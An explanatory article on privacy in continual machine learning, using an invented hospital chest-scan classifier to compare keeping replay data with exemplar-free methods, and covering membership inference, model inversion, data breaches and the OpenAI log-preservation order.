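# Keeping old training data or keeping only the model: privacy in continual machine learning

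## What a continual learner keeps, and how training data can leak

In continual learning, one model trains on a sequence of datasets that arrive over time, without starting afresh each time. Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that receives a chest scan and returns a probability for each diagnosis it covers. Every quarter, the hospital's engineers train it further on new patients' scans. The first quarter's scans come from the general wards, and the classes are "no finding" and "bacterial pneumonia". The second quarter's scans come from the hospital's HIV clinic, and the engineers add a class for *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly strikes people with weakened immune systems. Researchers call each quarter's batch a task. When the second quarter's training begins, the hospital has to decide what to do with the first quarter's scans. It can keep some or all of them and train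 on them again, or delete them and keep only the model and a few summaries. Researchers disagree about which choice better protects patients' privacy.

The hospital is invented, but real ones have reason to update their models. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, the incoming data shifted and predictions got worse for several groups of patients. Updating the model whenever a statistical test detected a shift improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers tried updating on the most recent 7 to 270 days of records and on all records to date. Only the second approach requires keeping patient records permanently.

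### Forgetting, and the benchmark of retraining on everything

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on the current data. If those data all come from the HIV clinic, training does not penalise a growing error on the first quarter's scans, and the weights drift away from the values that suited them. This causes catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks. Milder forms are common. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, describe a language model that learned from news published between 1969 and 2017 and was then updated on news from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell by 10% on the new years but rose by 5% on the old ones, so the updates made the model worse overall if every year counts equally.

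A classifier that gains new classes must also learn to tell them apart from the old ones, a problem that Momeni and Liu (2025) call inter-task class separation in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*. Data on bacterial pneumonia and *Pneumocystis* pneumonia arrive in different quarters, so the classifier never trains on both together and has no data for learning the boundary between them. Freezing the old weights does not help with this problem.

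Both difficulties go away if the hospital trains a new model from scratch every quarter on all the scans it has ever collected. This is called joint training, and researchers treat its accuracy as the upper bound when they evaluate other methods. According to Verwimp and colleagues, it is also the usual practice in industry, though it takes a great deal of computing for the largest models. A hospital would need less computing, but it would have to keep every patient's scans indefinitely.

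Replay is a compromise in which the hospital keeps a sample of old records, called exemplars, in a replay buffer and mixes them into later training. If the buffer holds everything, replay is the same as joint training. Most researchers keep the buffer very small or don't use one. Of the 77 continual learning papers that Verwimp and colleagues collected from four major conferences, all but three limited the number of stored samples, and the majority stored none. Methods that keep no original records once a task is over are called exemplar-free.

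### What passes from one task to the next

An exemplar-free method still has to keep something, or there would be no continuity between one quarter and the next. Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, who want to put everything that training keeps or releases under differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the output), write a single task as

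M_t : (D_t, S_{t−1}) → (Z_t, S_t)

At task *t* the training procedure M_t takes the new data D_t and the state S_{t−1} left over from before. It produces a release Z_t, here the classifier that doctors use, and a new state S_t for the next quarter. The notation separates what the hospital publishes from what it merely keeps. The carried-over state can contain any of the following:

- Original records, in the form of a replay buffer.
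- Old weights. Training usually starts from them, and some methods also keep a frozen copy of the old model and train the new one to match its answers.
- Importance scores, one number for each weight, which estimate how much the earlier diagnoses depended on it. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, adds a penalty for changing the weights with high scores.
- Prototypes and feature statistics. A network turns each scan into a feature vector, a list of numbers, before classifying it. The average of these vectors over one diagnosis is the prototype of that diagnosis, and some methods keep variances or covariances as well.
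- A generator, a second network that produces synthetic scans resembling the old ones, for use in replay.
- The list of class labels.

Privacy is one reason to move down this list. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) replaces raw exemplars with prototypes or synthetic images to reduce memory use and privacy risk. Yet every item on the list derives from patients, even the labels. Tobaben and colleagues illustrate this with two training sets that differ by one person, whose diagnosis nobody else in the data shares. Anyone who knows about that person and sees the longer list of labels can tell which training set the model came from. This is a thought experiment, and they report no real case, but it shows that an item's size is a poor guide to its risk, and that it is better to ask which patient the item exposes and to whom.

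### Four observers

An intruder in the data store, whether a thief with a stolen password or a curious employee, sees the whole of S_t. If the hospital keeps a replay buffer, the intruder can read the scans directly. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, note a growing recognition that replacing names with pseudonyms does not by itself prevent re-identification in large, detailed datasets. If the hospital has deleted its scans, the intruder finds only data such as weights and averages, and has to infer patient information from them.

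A user who can only query the model sends in a scan and gets back a set of probabilities, or perhaps only the top diagnosis. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, call this black-box access. Such a user could never see the stored scans, so deleting the first quarter's scans doesn't reduce their access. The privacy risk here comes from whatever trace the scans left in the weights.

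Someone who holds the weights, such as a partner hospital that has received the model as a file, has white-box access. They can do everything a querying user can, with no query limit or log. Sources disagree on how much more the weights reveal. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that access to weights, gradients or activations makes stronger inference possible. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) consider only query access, on the ground that black-box attacks can do as well as white-box ones. The file may also contain more than weights. Momeni and Liu describe classifiers that assign a scan to the nearest class average, or prototype. These classifiers cannot work without their prototypes, so the file must include them.

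The last observer collects and compares successive versions of the model, such as the March and June releases. If the error on one scan drops sharply between the two, the scan probably entered training in the second quarter, which in the example means it came from the HIV clinic.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attack that decides whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose a patient of the HIV clinic has clear lungs, so the correct label for his scan is "no finding", but old rib fractures make the scan unlike most others. The usual measure of a classifier's error on a scan is its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. Suppose also that a classifier gives "no finding" a probability of 0.60 (a loss of 0.51) if it never trained on his scan, and 0.99 (a loss of 0.01) if it did. An attacker who has a copy of the scan, perhaps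 from an employer's medical check, submits it to the classifier and gets 0.99, which suggests that the scan was in the training data.

That figure alone proves little, since any decent classifier will give 0.99 to an easy scan. The attacker needs to know how models behave on this scan with and without it in their training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, built their Likelihood Ratio Attack, LiRA, around this comparison. The attacker trains many "shadow models" on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without, and notes the confidence of each in the correct label. After rescaling, the two sets of values form two roughly bell-shaped curves. The attacker then computes

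Λ = p(observed confidence | record in training) / p(observed confidence | record not in training)

and concludes that the record was a member if Λ is large enough. The gap between the curves reflects memorisation, the retention of information about particular records beyond the general pattern. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, score memorisation as the difference between the average probabilities of the correct label with and without the record, and count a record as memorised above 0.25. The patient with the fractures would score 0.39. It is no accident that his scan is an odd one: when Khalil and colleagues looked at models that perform almost as well on new data as on their training data, they found that the records still open to attack were often outliers, far from the average of their class.

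An attacker who already has the man's scan, which shows healthy lungs, can still learn from its membership in the training data that he was a patient of the HIV clinic. Knolle and colleagues give an example from oncology, a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so finding a person's blood test there reveals the diagnosis. Membership in a dataset drawn from the general population may reveal nothing of interest. The harm therefore depends on how narrow the group behind the data is, and a single quarter's batch often covers a much narrower group than the hospital's patients as a whole.

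An attacker does not always need the complete record. In the same audit, some emergency patients remained easy to identify as members of the training set when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, complaints and vital signs. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), later work by the same group, found that a patient's training data can also affect predictions on records the model has never seen. The group trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and tested them on the same patients' later records. With a random forest, an older type of model common in medicine, including a patient's earlier records in training significantly changed the prediction for 2.25% of later records, compared with 93.53% of the training records. For electrocardiograms, the group still detected the effect in some records more than 25 years after the patient's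 last training record.

### How to score an attack

On an equal mix of members and non-members, random guessing is right 50% of the time. An AUC of 50% also means guessing. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots members found against false alarms, and it equals the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Averages like these can be badly misleading. Carlini and colleagues applied a plain loss threshold to a classifier of small photographs and got 60% accuracy. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the method rates most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at recognising non-members, which exposes nobody. They also compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Only the first is a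 threat, although both have the same average accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues therefore propose fixing a very low rate of false alarms, such as 0.1% of non-members, and counting the share of members that an attacker finds. On the photographs the loss threshold found none and LiRA found 8.4%. What this means for a patient depends on how rare members are. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use the formula

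precision = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + (1 − *p*)·FPR)

where *p* is the share of members among the people tested, TPR the share of members found and FPR the false-alarm rate. Suppose the attacker tests 1,000 of the hospital's training patients and 9,000 outsiders. LiRA's figures would give 84 correct accusations and 9 false ones, a precision of 90%. With 99,000 outsiders there would be 99 false accusations, and a flagged person would more likely than not be innocent of membership. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% when one person in ten is a member, and these figures fall short of it.

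Even at a strict false-alarm rate, an attack's average success can hide a person who is badly exposed. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, cite a case in which, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker would find one record 99.9% of the time, while the average over all records was 4%. Across seven medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues found overall scores close to guessing, but the attack was nearly perfect for a few patients. On a set of skin images, about one in ten patients had an individual AUC of 0.95 or more under a large pre-trained network, compared with none under a small network.

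These individual scores are probably somewhat high, because Knolle and colleagues trained each model on a random half of the same fixed pool of data. Jälkö and colleagues show that this can make the models look more alike than they would if each had fresh data, which narrows the two bell curves and exaggerates the gap between them. If the simplest correction applies in full, a measured AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a true value of about 0.88, which is still well above guessing.

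### Reconstruction

Reconstruction goes further than membership inference by recovering all or part of the content of training records. An attacker can have a generative model produce many candidate outputs, then use a membership test to pick out those that copy real training data. False alarms are a bigger problem here than missed records, because a false alarm treats made-up output as somebody's record, while a miss only reduces how much the attacker recovers. Knolle and colleagues point out that researchers have already extracted full individual records from large language models and from diffusion models, which generate images.

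The hospital's classifier outputs only a handful of probabilities, not images, so reconstructing a scan through queries alone is much harder than membership inference. A generator kept for replay, however, is meant to produce images that resemble old patients' scans. If the hospital deletes its records but keeps a generator, it still has a model of a type from which researchers have already extracted training images.

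## The case for deleting past data

Researchers who build exemplar-free methods, which store no past examples, usually give their reason briefly. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, cite "privacy or memory constraints" and then present a method that keeps an average and a covariance for each class instead of images. Smith, Tian and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, explain that many applications involve "private user data that cannot be stored long term". For example, a company may collect records, update its model within hours or a day, and then have to delete them. They also avoid generating substitute images, because a generator may memorise sensitive images and images recovered from the model's own weights raise the same concern. These restrictions greatly reduce accuracy. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a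 standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, adding ten classes at a time, their best exemplar-free method ended at 25.2% accuracy, against 56.2% for joint training on all the classes at once.

Of the four observers, the intruder in the data store matters most to the argument behind these short statements. As long as a scan is stored, anyone who opens the file can see the whole image and its diagnosis, without needing shadow models or risking false alarms. This exposure doesn't depend on the price of storage, since a scan on a free disk is just as readable.

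### Thieves and people with permission

Mercor, a startup that recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to help produce training data for AI companies, confirmed a security breach in spring 2026. The attackers came in through LiteLLM, an open-source software package (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). They had used a maintainer's credentials to publish two malicious versions, which stayed online for roughly 40 minutes (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*). The exposed data included contractors' biometrics and screenshots of their computers, and at least seven class actions followed (OECD, 2026, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*). A hacking group claimed to have taken more than 4 terabytes, which Mercor had not confirmed, and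 OpenAI was investigating whether its own training data had leaked.

A hospital could lose its replay buffer the same way even if its own staff made no mistake. It could also lose the buffer through a storage folder that someone left open to the internet.

Staff are harder to keep out, because replay requires the engineers' software to read the buffer at every update. UK Biobank, a charity that shares health data on more than 500,000 volunteers with researchers, had trouble with people it had given access. In April 2026, three vendors offered its data on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba, and one listing covered 500,000 people (Hallam, 2026, *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China*). The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* traces the data to three research institutions with legitimate access and reports that Alibaba removed the listings before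 anyone bought the data. The charity's own investigators confirmed in UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) that the data had left its cloud platform in breach of the researchers' agreement.

The volunteers had given their data for medical research, so the sale was also a reuse for a new purpose. Data can also be reused without being sold. A hospital that keeps scans to protect its classifier's accuracy could later train a second model on them, say to predict the length of a hospital stay, and sell an insurer access to that model. The new model's users could then attempt membership inference on the same patients, so the privacy risk isn't limited to the stored data.

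UK Biobank had removed direct identifiers, but the records still held genome sequences, hospital diagnoses and biological measures. The campaign group medConfidential (2026), in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)*, describes how someone can link such records to a person. Removing names stops a stranger from looking up a participant, but somebody who already knows a few facts about the participant can still find the matching record and read the rest. If a colleague of the man with the old rib fractures knew about his accident, the colleague could pick his scan out of a buffer without names, see which batch it came from and learn that he attended the HIV clinic.

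UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, disputes that this has happened. In a March 2026 letter to participants, *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, he wrote that after 14 years "we have no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". He was responding to newspaper reports that researchers had accidentally put participants' data in online repositories along with their computer code. The Next Web reports dozens of such leaks. Collins's statement carries some weight, but a person who recognises an acquaintance in a dataset has little reason to report it, and the letter came before the Alibaba listings.

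When a hospital deletes a scan from its replay buffer, a copy remains in last month's backup, and perhaps another on the laptop of an engineer who was testing something. These places may be easier to break into than the main store. A replay buffer might hold a few hundred scans, far fewer than UK Biobank, so its theft would hurt fewer people, but each of them would lose their privacy just as completely.

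Stored data can also outlast a patient's consent. A patient may agree to the use of his scan in the first quarter and withdraw consent in the third. If nobody removes the scan, the next update trains on it again and leaves a new trace in the weights, which partner hospitals and users who query the model can then probe. This is a problem regardless of legal limits on storage.

### The order to keep deleted chats

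A court can also stop a company from deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles in training, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI keep all its logs, but asked whether it could set apart or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

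On 13 May 2025, Wang changed course and directed OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. She wrote in *In re OpenAI* (2025) that the company still had not said whether it would take such steps without an order, and that the volume of deleted conversations appeared to be significant. She declined to reconsider a few days later (Duane Morris, 2025, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to pare back the order (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*).

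The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI could delete new chats again but had to keep those it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the chats of accounts linked to a list of web domains, many of them news sites. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have expected it to be gone by the end of July, but OpenAI still held a copy in October. OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that only a small, audited legal and security team could open these logs, and that it would not turn them over to the newspaper or the court at that time.

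OpenAI did have to hand over other logs. In January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders to produce 20 million chats. *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* (ABA Journal) reports that he thought Wang had weighed users' privacy adequately, given the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order. In March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million conversations, which *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes as "recently discovered". Their late discovery matters for deletion because a company can only erase data it knows it has.

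The observers here are the opposing side's lawyers and experts, who see records that the users never meant for them. Deletion protects people from this only if it happens before the dispute. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A hospital that emptied its replay buffer after a patient sued over a misdiagnosis could face the same accusation.

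### How replay uses its records

A replay buffer carries two further risks, which come from how engineers fill it and train on it. When a task ends, the training procedure keeps some of its records and discards the rest. A common setting for CIFAR-100 is to store 2,000 of the 50,000 training images. Split equally among classes, that allows 200 images per class after the first ten classes but only 20 once the network has learned all 100, so the procedure keeps discarding old images to make room.

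*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ways to choose which records to keep in a replay buffer. Reservoir sampling gives every record seen so far the same chance of being kept, so after 20,000 scans, a buffer of 500 would hold each one with a probability of 2.5%. Class-prototype sampling prefers records whose feature vectors lie near the average of their class. Gradient-based selection uses the way training on a record would change the model's weights. One version keeps the records that would change the weights in the most varied directions, which tends to bring in unusual cases.

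The last two methods expose different patients. Choosing records near the class average fills the buffer with clear, textbook examples of a diagnosis. An intruder learns the most from these, but they are easy to classify, so a membership attack reveals little about them. A buffer that favours unusual records is more likely to include the man with the rib fractures. His scan was already the kind that Khalil and colleagues found most open to membership inference, and once it is in the buffer, the hospital trains on it again every quarter.

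In the simplest form of replay, each training step mixes stored and new records in one batch. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Desai, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning with Differential Privacy*, used 100 new images and 50 stored ones per step. If a hospital used the same batch sizes with 5,000 new scans and a buffer of 500, one pass through the new scans would take 50 steps and draw 2,500 times from the buffer. The network would see each new scan once and each stored scan about five times, or 25 times if the buffer held only 100. A smaller buffer therefore exposes fewer patients' scans to an intruder but trains more often on each one that remains, unless the engineers also draw fewer stored scans per step. Wen and colleagues warn that a model can overfit its buffer, fitting the stored records better than others of the same kind. Membership attackers look for this difference.

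Stored records can influence the weights even when the network does not learn from them directly. Desai and colleagues built on A-GEM, a method that uses the buffer as a check on each update. Let *g* be the gradient from the new data and *g*_ref the gradient from a sample of stored records. If following *g* would increase the error on the stored records, the method removes the conflicting part:

g̃ = g − (gᵀg_ref / g_refᵀg_ref) · g_ref

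Each such correction depends on old patients' scans, so each one can leak a little about them. Desai and colleagues calculated how this adds up in a version that puts random noise into every gradient. Differential privacy measures the possible leakage with a number ε: adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for rare failures. For a record from task *i*, after *T* tasks, they obtain

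ε_i(T) = ε_i + (T − i) · ε′_i

where ε_i is the cost of learning the task in the first place and ε′_i is the cost of replaying it during one later task. Suppose that learning costs 0.85 and each replay 1.47, two values that appear in their experiments. For a record from the first of 17 tasks, ε rises from 0.85 to about 24.4. The factor e^ε rises from 2.3 to roughly 38 billion, which is no protection at all. If the hospital had deleted the record after its own task and carried forward only the noisy weights, ε would have stayed at 0.85 through all the later tasks.

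This is the best formal argument for deletion, but it has limits. The figure is an upper bound on leakage, and the real leakage may be far lower. Whether replayed records leave deeper traces has to be measured. Ordinary training adds no noise, so it has no such bound, with or without a buffer. Desai and colleagues also identified an alternative to deletion, which is to use one randomly chosen block of the buffer at each step instead of all of it.

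### Locks and short retention periods

A hospital that keeps its buffer can reduce the privacy risk with encryption and limits on access, but neither removes it. Encryption defeats a thief who steals a disk or copies files without the key. However, the training software has to decrypt the scans to use them, and malicious code running alongside it, like the code attackers slipped into LiteLLM, may be able to read whatever the software reads. Limits on access reduce the number of people who can misuse a record. UK Biobank had such limits, with a controlled platform and signed agreements, and its data still got out through approved institutions. Neither measure helps against a court, which can order the owner of the key to decrypt the data.

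Short retention protects privacy more because it means deleting data on a schedule. Wang's order applied only from 13 May 2025 onwards, so chats that OpenAI had already deleted stayed deleted. But the order then suspended scheduled deletion for more than four months, and affected users could do nothing about it.

Short retention also defeats the purpose of replay. The first quarter's scans are useful later because later quarters contain few like them, so the hospital needs them for as long as the classifier has to recognise bacterial pneumonia. That need has no end date, so the usual rule on retention doesn't set one for deletion. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, states the rule in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for."

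The preservation order did not affect OpenAI's business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because the company had never stored their prompts or the answers. If the hospital deleted each quarter's scans after training, it would similarly have no past scans for a thief to steal or a court to demand. People who can query the model might still learn about the scans, however, because the classifier was trained on them, whereas OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

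## Learning without old data by restraining the model or generating substitutes

If the hospital deletes the first quarter's scans, its engineers need another way to stop the classifier from forgetting bacterial pneumonia while it trains on scans of the HIV clinic's patients. They can restrain the classifier by penalising changes to its weights or outputs, or they can train it on artificial scans in place of the deleted ones. Researchers developed the basic versions between 2016 and 2019 and still use them as baselines. Every version keeps something computed from patients' scans.

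### Penalising changes to the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, holds the weights with high importance scores close to their old values and lets the rest move. Training minimises the following loss, which van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, explains in detail:

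L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new scans, θ_i is the current value of weight *i*, θ*_i is its value at the end of the old training, and F_i is its importance score. λ sets how much the old quarters count relative to the new one.

Suppose the classifier has only two weights, both ended the first quarter at 1, and their importance scores are 10 and 0.1. On the new scans alone the loss is (θ₁² + θ₂²)/2, which would pull both weights to 0. With λ = 1, training minimises

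(θ₁² + θ₂²)/2 + ½ · [10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]

Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives θ₁ + 10(θ₁ − 1) = 0 and θ₂ + 0.1(θ₂ − 1) = 0, so θ₁ ≈ 0.91 and θ₂ ≈ 0.09. The important weight hardly moves, and the unimportant one moves most of the way to the value that suits the new scans. If the penalty describes the old loss correctly, the loss on the old scans rises by about 0.08, compared with 5.05 without a penalty, but the loss on the new scans stops at 0.42 instead of falling to 0. In a real network the penalty is only an approximation, because it treats the old loss as a smooth bowl around the old weights and ignores interactions between weights.

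The engineers have to compute the importance scores after the first quarter's training ends and before they delete the scans. They run the scans through the finished network once more. For each scan they calculate how the logarithm of the predicted probability, ln *p*, would respond to a small change in each weight, square the result, and average over the scans:

F_i = average of (∂ ln *p* / ∂θ_i)²

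The full definition also averages over every possible diagnosis, weighted by the probability the network gives it. A common shortcut uses only the correct diagnosis. van de Ven compared five ways of doing the calculation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, split into five tasks of two classes each. Final accuracy was 84.9% with the full calculation, 83.3% with the shortcut and 69.5% with no penalty. Doing the full calculation on only 500 images per task gave 84.6%.

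An importance score is an average over patients, but some contribute far more than others. Suppose a classifier has two diagnoses, one weight and one input *x*. Under the shortcut, a scan contributes (1 − *p*)²*x*², where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct diagnosis. A scan with *p* = 0.60 adds 1,600 times as much as one with *p* = 0.99 and the same *x*. The scores therefore mostly reflect patients whom the classifier still fits badly after training. The man with the old rib fractures would add little, because the classifier has memorised his scan in its weights and gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99.

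How much the hospital stores depends on the version of EWC. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes a version in which each earlier task has its own penalty, with its own old weights and scores. In an example from *SLE-FNO* (2026), training on a fourth task adds up the penalties of the previous three. After a year of quarterly updates, an intruder in the data store would find a snapshot of the classifier from every quarter and could compare them, as could someone who collected successive releases. A later version, which van de Ven uses, has a single penalty for all the old data. In both versions the hospital can keep the scores to itself, since a partner hospital doesn't need them to run the classifier.

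*Towards continual learning in medical imaging* (2018) tested EWC on two tasks in sequence, assuming the first dataset was no longer available. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) still describes it as one of the standard ways to reduce forgetting. The plain L2 penalty is simpler. It gives every weight the same importance, so the hospital needs only the old weights and no importance scores. In the example above, though, the L2 penalty would leave both weights at 0.5, and the loss on the old scans would rise by 1.26 instead of 0.08.

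### Using the old outputs as targets

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem introduced in 2016, restrains the classifier's outputs and leaves the weights free to move. It relies on distillation, which means training one network to match the outputs of another. Before the second quarter's training starts, the engineers run each new scan through the old classifier and record the probabilities. The new classifier then has to learn the correct diagnosis and also reproduce the old probabilities for the old diagnoses:

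L = L_new − λ · Σ_c p_old(c | x) · ln p_new(c | x)

Here *x* is a new scan and *c* runs over the old diagnoses. Suppose a patient of the HIV clinic has *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. The old classifier has no label for it and gives "no finding" 0.3 and "bacterial pneumonia" 0.7. If the new classifier still splits its probability between these two labels this way, the sum is 0.61, its minimum. If training has pushed the split to 0.9 and 0.1, the sum rises to 1.64 and the loss pushes the classifier back. The old output is wrong for this patient, but it depends on the patterns that the old classifier used to separate the two diagnoses, so matching it helps preserve them.

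The method works only to the extent that the new scans elicit those patterns. If few of the HIV clinic's patients have anything resembling bacterial pneumonia, the old model's outputs on their scans carry little information about it.

With distillation, the hospital keeps less than with the other methods. It needs only the old weights, from which it would start training anyway, and the list of labels. The recorded probabilities concern the new patients, and the hospital can delete them after the update. The old patients are then exposed only through what the weights reveal about them.

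### Training a generator on the old scans

Replay with artificial data avoids this dependence on the new scans. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, proposed training two networks side by side, a classifier and a generator that produces images like those in the training data. In the hospital's case the procedure would run as follows:

1. In the first quarter, the engineers train both networks on the real scans and then delete the scans.
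2. In the second quarter, the old generator produces artificial scans and the old classifier labels them.
3. The engineers mix these with the new real scans and train a new classifier on the mixture.
4. They train a new generator on the same mixture, so that it can produce scans from both quarters, and discard the old one.

If *r* is the share of weight given to real data, the loss for the new classifier is

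L = r · (loss on the new scans) + (1 − r) · (loss on artificial scans, with the old classifier's outputs as the targets)

Shin and colleagues trained a chain of five classifiers on handwritten digits. Only the first saw real images, and each later one learned from the generator and classifier before it. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 98.6% along the chain. In a separate test, replaying random noise instead of generated digits did nothing to prevent forgetting. The researchers suggested that the method would suit situations with privacy concerns because it doesn't require going back to the real data.

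The hospital does, however, keep a generator that it trained directly on patients' scans. Shin and colleagues point out that generative replay is equivalent to joint training if the generator reproduces the distribution of the old data. The generator's usefulness therefore depends on how much information about the old scans it holds. That information need not be about individuals. A generator could learn what bacterial pneumonia looks like across thousands of patients without being able to reproduce any one patient's scan. But if only one patient in the data has a particular pattern of old fractures, the generator can learn that pattern only from his scans.

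### Recovering images from the classifier itself

A hospital can produce substitutes even without a generator. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, presented a method called DeepInversion, which starts with an image of random noise and a chosen class. It adjusts the pixels step by step until a trained classifier assigns the image to that class, while the weights stay fixed. On its own, this produces images that look like noise to a person. DeepInversion therefore adds a term that favours smooth, natural-looking images and another that uses statistics inside the network. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which store a running mean and variance of their inputs during training. The method asks for images whose own means and variances match the stored ones:

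loss for the chosen class + smoothness term + α · Σ_l ( ‖μ_l − stored mean_l‖ + ‖σ²_l − stored variance_l‖ )

where *l* runs over the layers and α sets the weight of the match.

To test the images, Yin and colleagues used them as the only training data for a new network, which learned to copy the outputs of the original. The original network had 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the images came from the class loss alone, the new network reached 13.6%, little better than guessing among ten classes. Adding the smoothness term raised this to 30.0%, and adding the stored means and variances raised it to 91.4%. An extension that searches for images on which the two networks disagree brought it to 93.3%. Yin and colleagues wrote that the stored means and variances "store the history of previously seen data".

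The hospital keeps only the classifier here. But if someone can regenerate recognisable images of the old classes from the classifier's file, the file still holds information about those classes after the scans are deleted. Yin and colleagues trace the idea of recovering class images this way to security research, where Fredrikson and colleagues had proposed it as an attack. The procedure needs the network's internal gradients, so a partner hospital with a copy of the file could run it as easily as the hospital's own engineers. A user who can only send in scans could not run it in this form.

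When a diagnosis has thousands of patients, the optimised image shows whatever the classifier associates with the label, which isn't necessarily any one patient's scan. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025) tested a similar question with generated faces, which its method used as replay data for a detector of manipulated photographs. Two face recognition programs rarely matched the generated faces to anyone in the original training set. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that any particular person is protected, because a low average can hide a few people whose faces the generator did reproduce. It is also little evidence about small classes. If a diagnosis has a single patient, as in the thought experiment by Tobaben and colleagues, what the classifier associates with the class comes from that person's scan.

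*Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (Honda, 2025) makes substitutes for old data from the new data instead. The method picks the new images closest to an old class, changes their pixels to move the old network's feature vectors towards that class's average, and uses them for distillation. The altered images look like new images with visible noise, so they show no old patient. Information from the old patients' data remains in the old weights, the class averages and a matrix that records how each class's features vary.

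### A public generator and a file of captions

A hospital could use a generator that somebody else trained on public images instead of training its own. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) describes a method called DREAM that does this. Before the old images are deleted, a second model writes a caption for each one, giving its exact category, colour, pose, background and what the subject is doing. DREAM keeps these captions, and in later tasks the public generator turns them into new images of the old classes.

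At first this worked badly. All the images of old classes were synthetic and all the images of new classes were real, so the network learned to separate synthetic from real. It then classified most real images of old classes as new classes. On CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes, average accuracy was 33.3%. DREAM also generates synthetic images of the new classes, compares them with the real ones, and finds the directions in the feature vectors that separate synthetic from real. Shrinking the features along these directions and aligning them by class raised accuracy to 69.7%.

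In such a scheme, the generator contains no information about the old patients, but the captions do. DREAM stores a caption for every old image, and the paper treats the captions as compatible with strict privacy constraints and their storage as negligible. That is reasonable for photographs of horses, but a chest scan caption detailed enough to be useful might read "male, clear lungs, three healed fractures on the left side, no finding". An intruder who knew about the man's accident could pick out his caption without seeing any image.

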